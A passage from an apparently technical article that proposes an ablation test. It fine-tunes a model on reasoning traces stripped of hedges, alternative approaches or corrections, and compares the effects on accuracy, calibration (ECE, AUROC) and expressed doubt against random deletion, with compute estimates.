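The usual scores might not reveal whether doubt is informative. When Jang, Choi and colleagues trained a model on random confidence labels, its ECE on GSM8K was roughly 0.11, about 0.05 higher than with the real labels but still only about half the untrained model's 0.207. Labels with no information about which questions are hard can evidently still reduce average overconfidence. Accuracy isn't a reliable test either, since Lippmann and Yang's student models improved by imitating scripted doubt.

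### A test for trace editing

To find out which kinds of doubt are worth keeping, a developer could extend the test suggested earlier by fine-tuning the same model on five versions of the same traces.

| Version | What the editor does |
|---|---|
| Original | Changes nothing |
| Without hedges | Turns tentative claims into plain ones and keeps every step |
| Without alternatives | Deletes approaches that the final solution doesn't use |
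| Without corrections | Deletes each mistake together with its correction |
| Random deletion | Deletes random sentences of the same total length |

The editor shouldn't see the reference answer, because the edits could then add certainty the teacher didn't have. The three targeted edits will remove different amounts of text, so a careful developer would compare each one with a random edit that removes the same amount. Zhao and colleagues' student models seemed to keep checking their work after training on traces without checks, because they had already learned the habit. The developer should therefore start with a model that hasn't trained on long traces, then repeat the test with one that has.

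Each student should answer both new questions of familiar types and questions from unfamiliar tasks, where Kim and colleagues found the most harm. Small benchmarks aren't enough, because two runs of the same model can differ by 15 points on the 30 problems of an AIME competition, as Robert and Qader note. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

The developer would compare accuracy, ECE and AUROC, asking for confidence in the same way each time. They would also count expressions of doubt per 1,000 tokens in right and wrong answers to the same questions, so that harder questions don't distort the comparison.

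| Result, compared with random deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No difference | The deleted passages taught the student no more than other text of the same length |
| Higher ECE, same AUROC | The student is surer of everything, and rescaling its confidence could fix much of this |
| Lower AUROC | The student has lost information about which answers are right |
| Lower accuracy on unfamiliar tasks only | The deleted passages helped the student with new kinds of problems |
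| Doubt equally common in right and wrong answers | The student's remaining hedges are mostly habit |

Many research groups would have enough compute for this training. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with CalibSFT for 200 steps took about 9 GPU-hours, so training each of the five versions three times at a similar scale would take about 130 GPU-hours, not counting the time to edit the traces and test the students.
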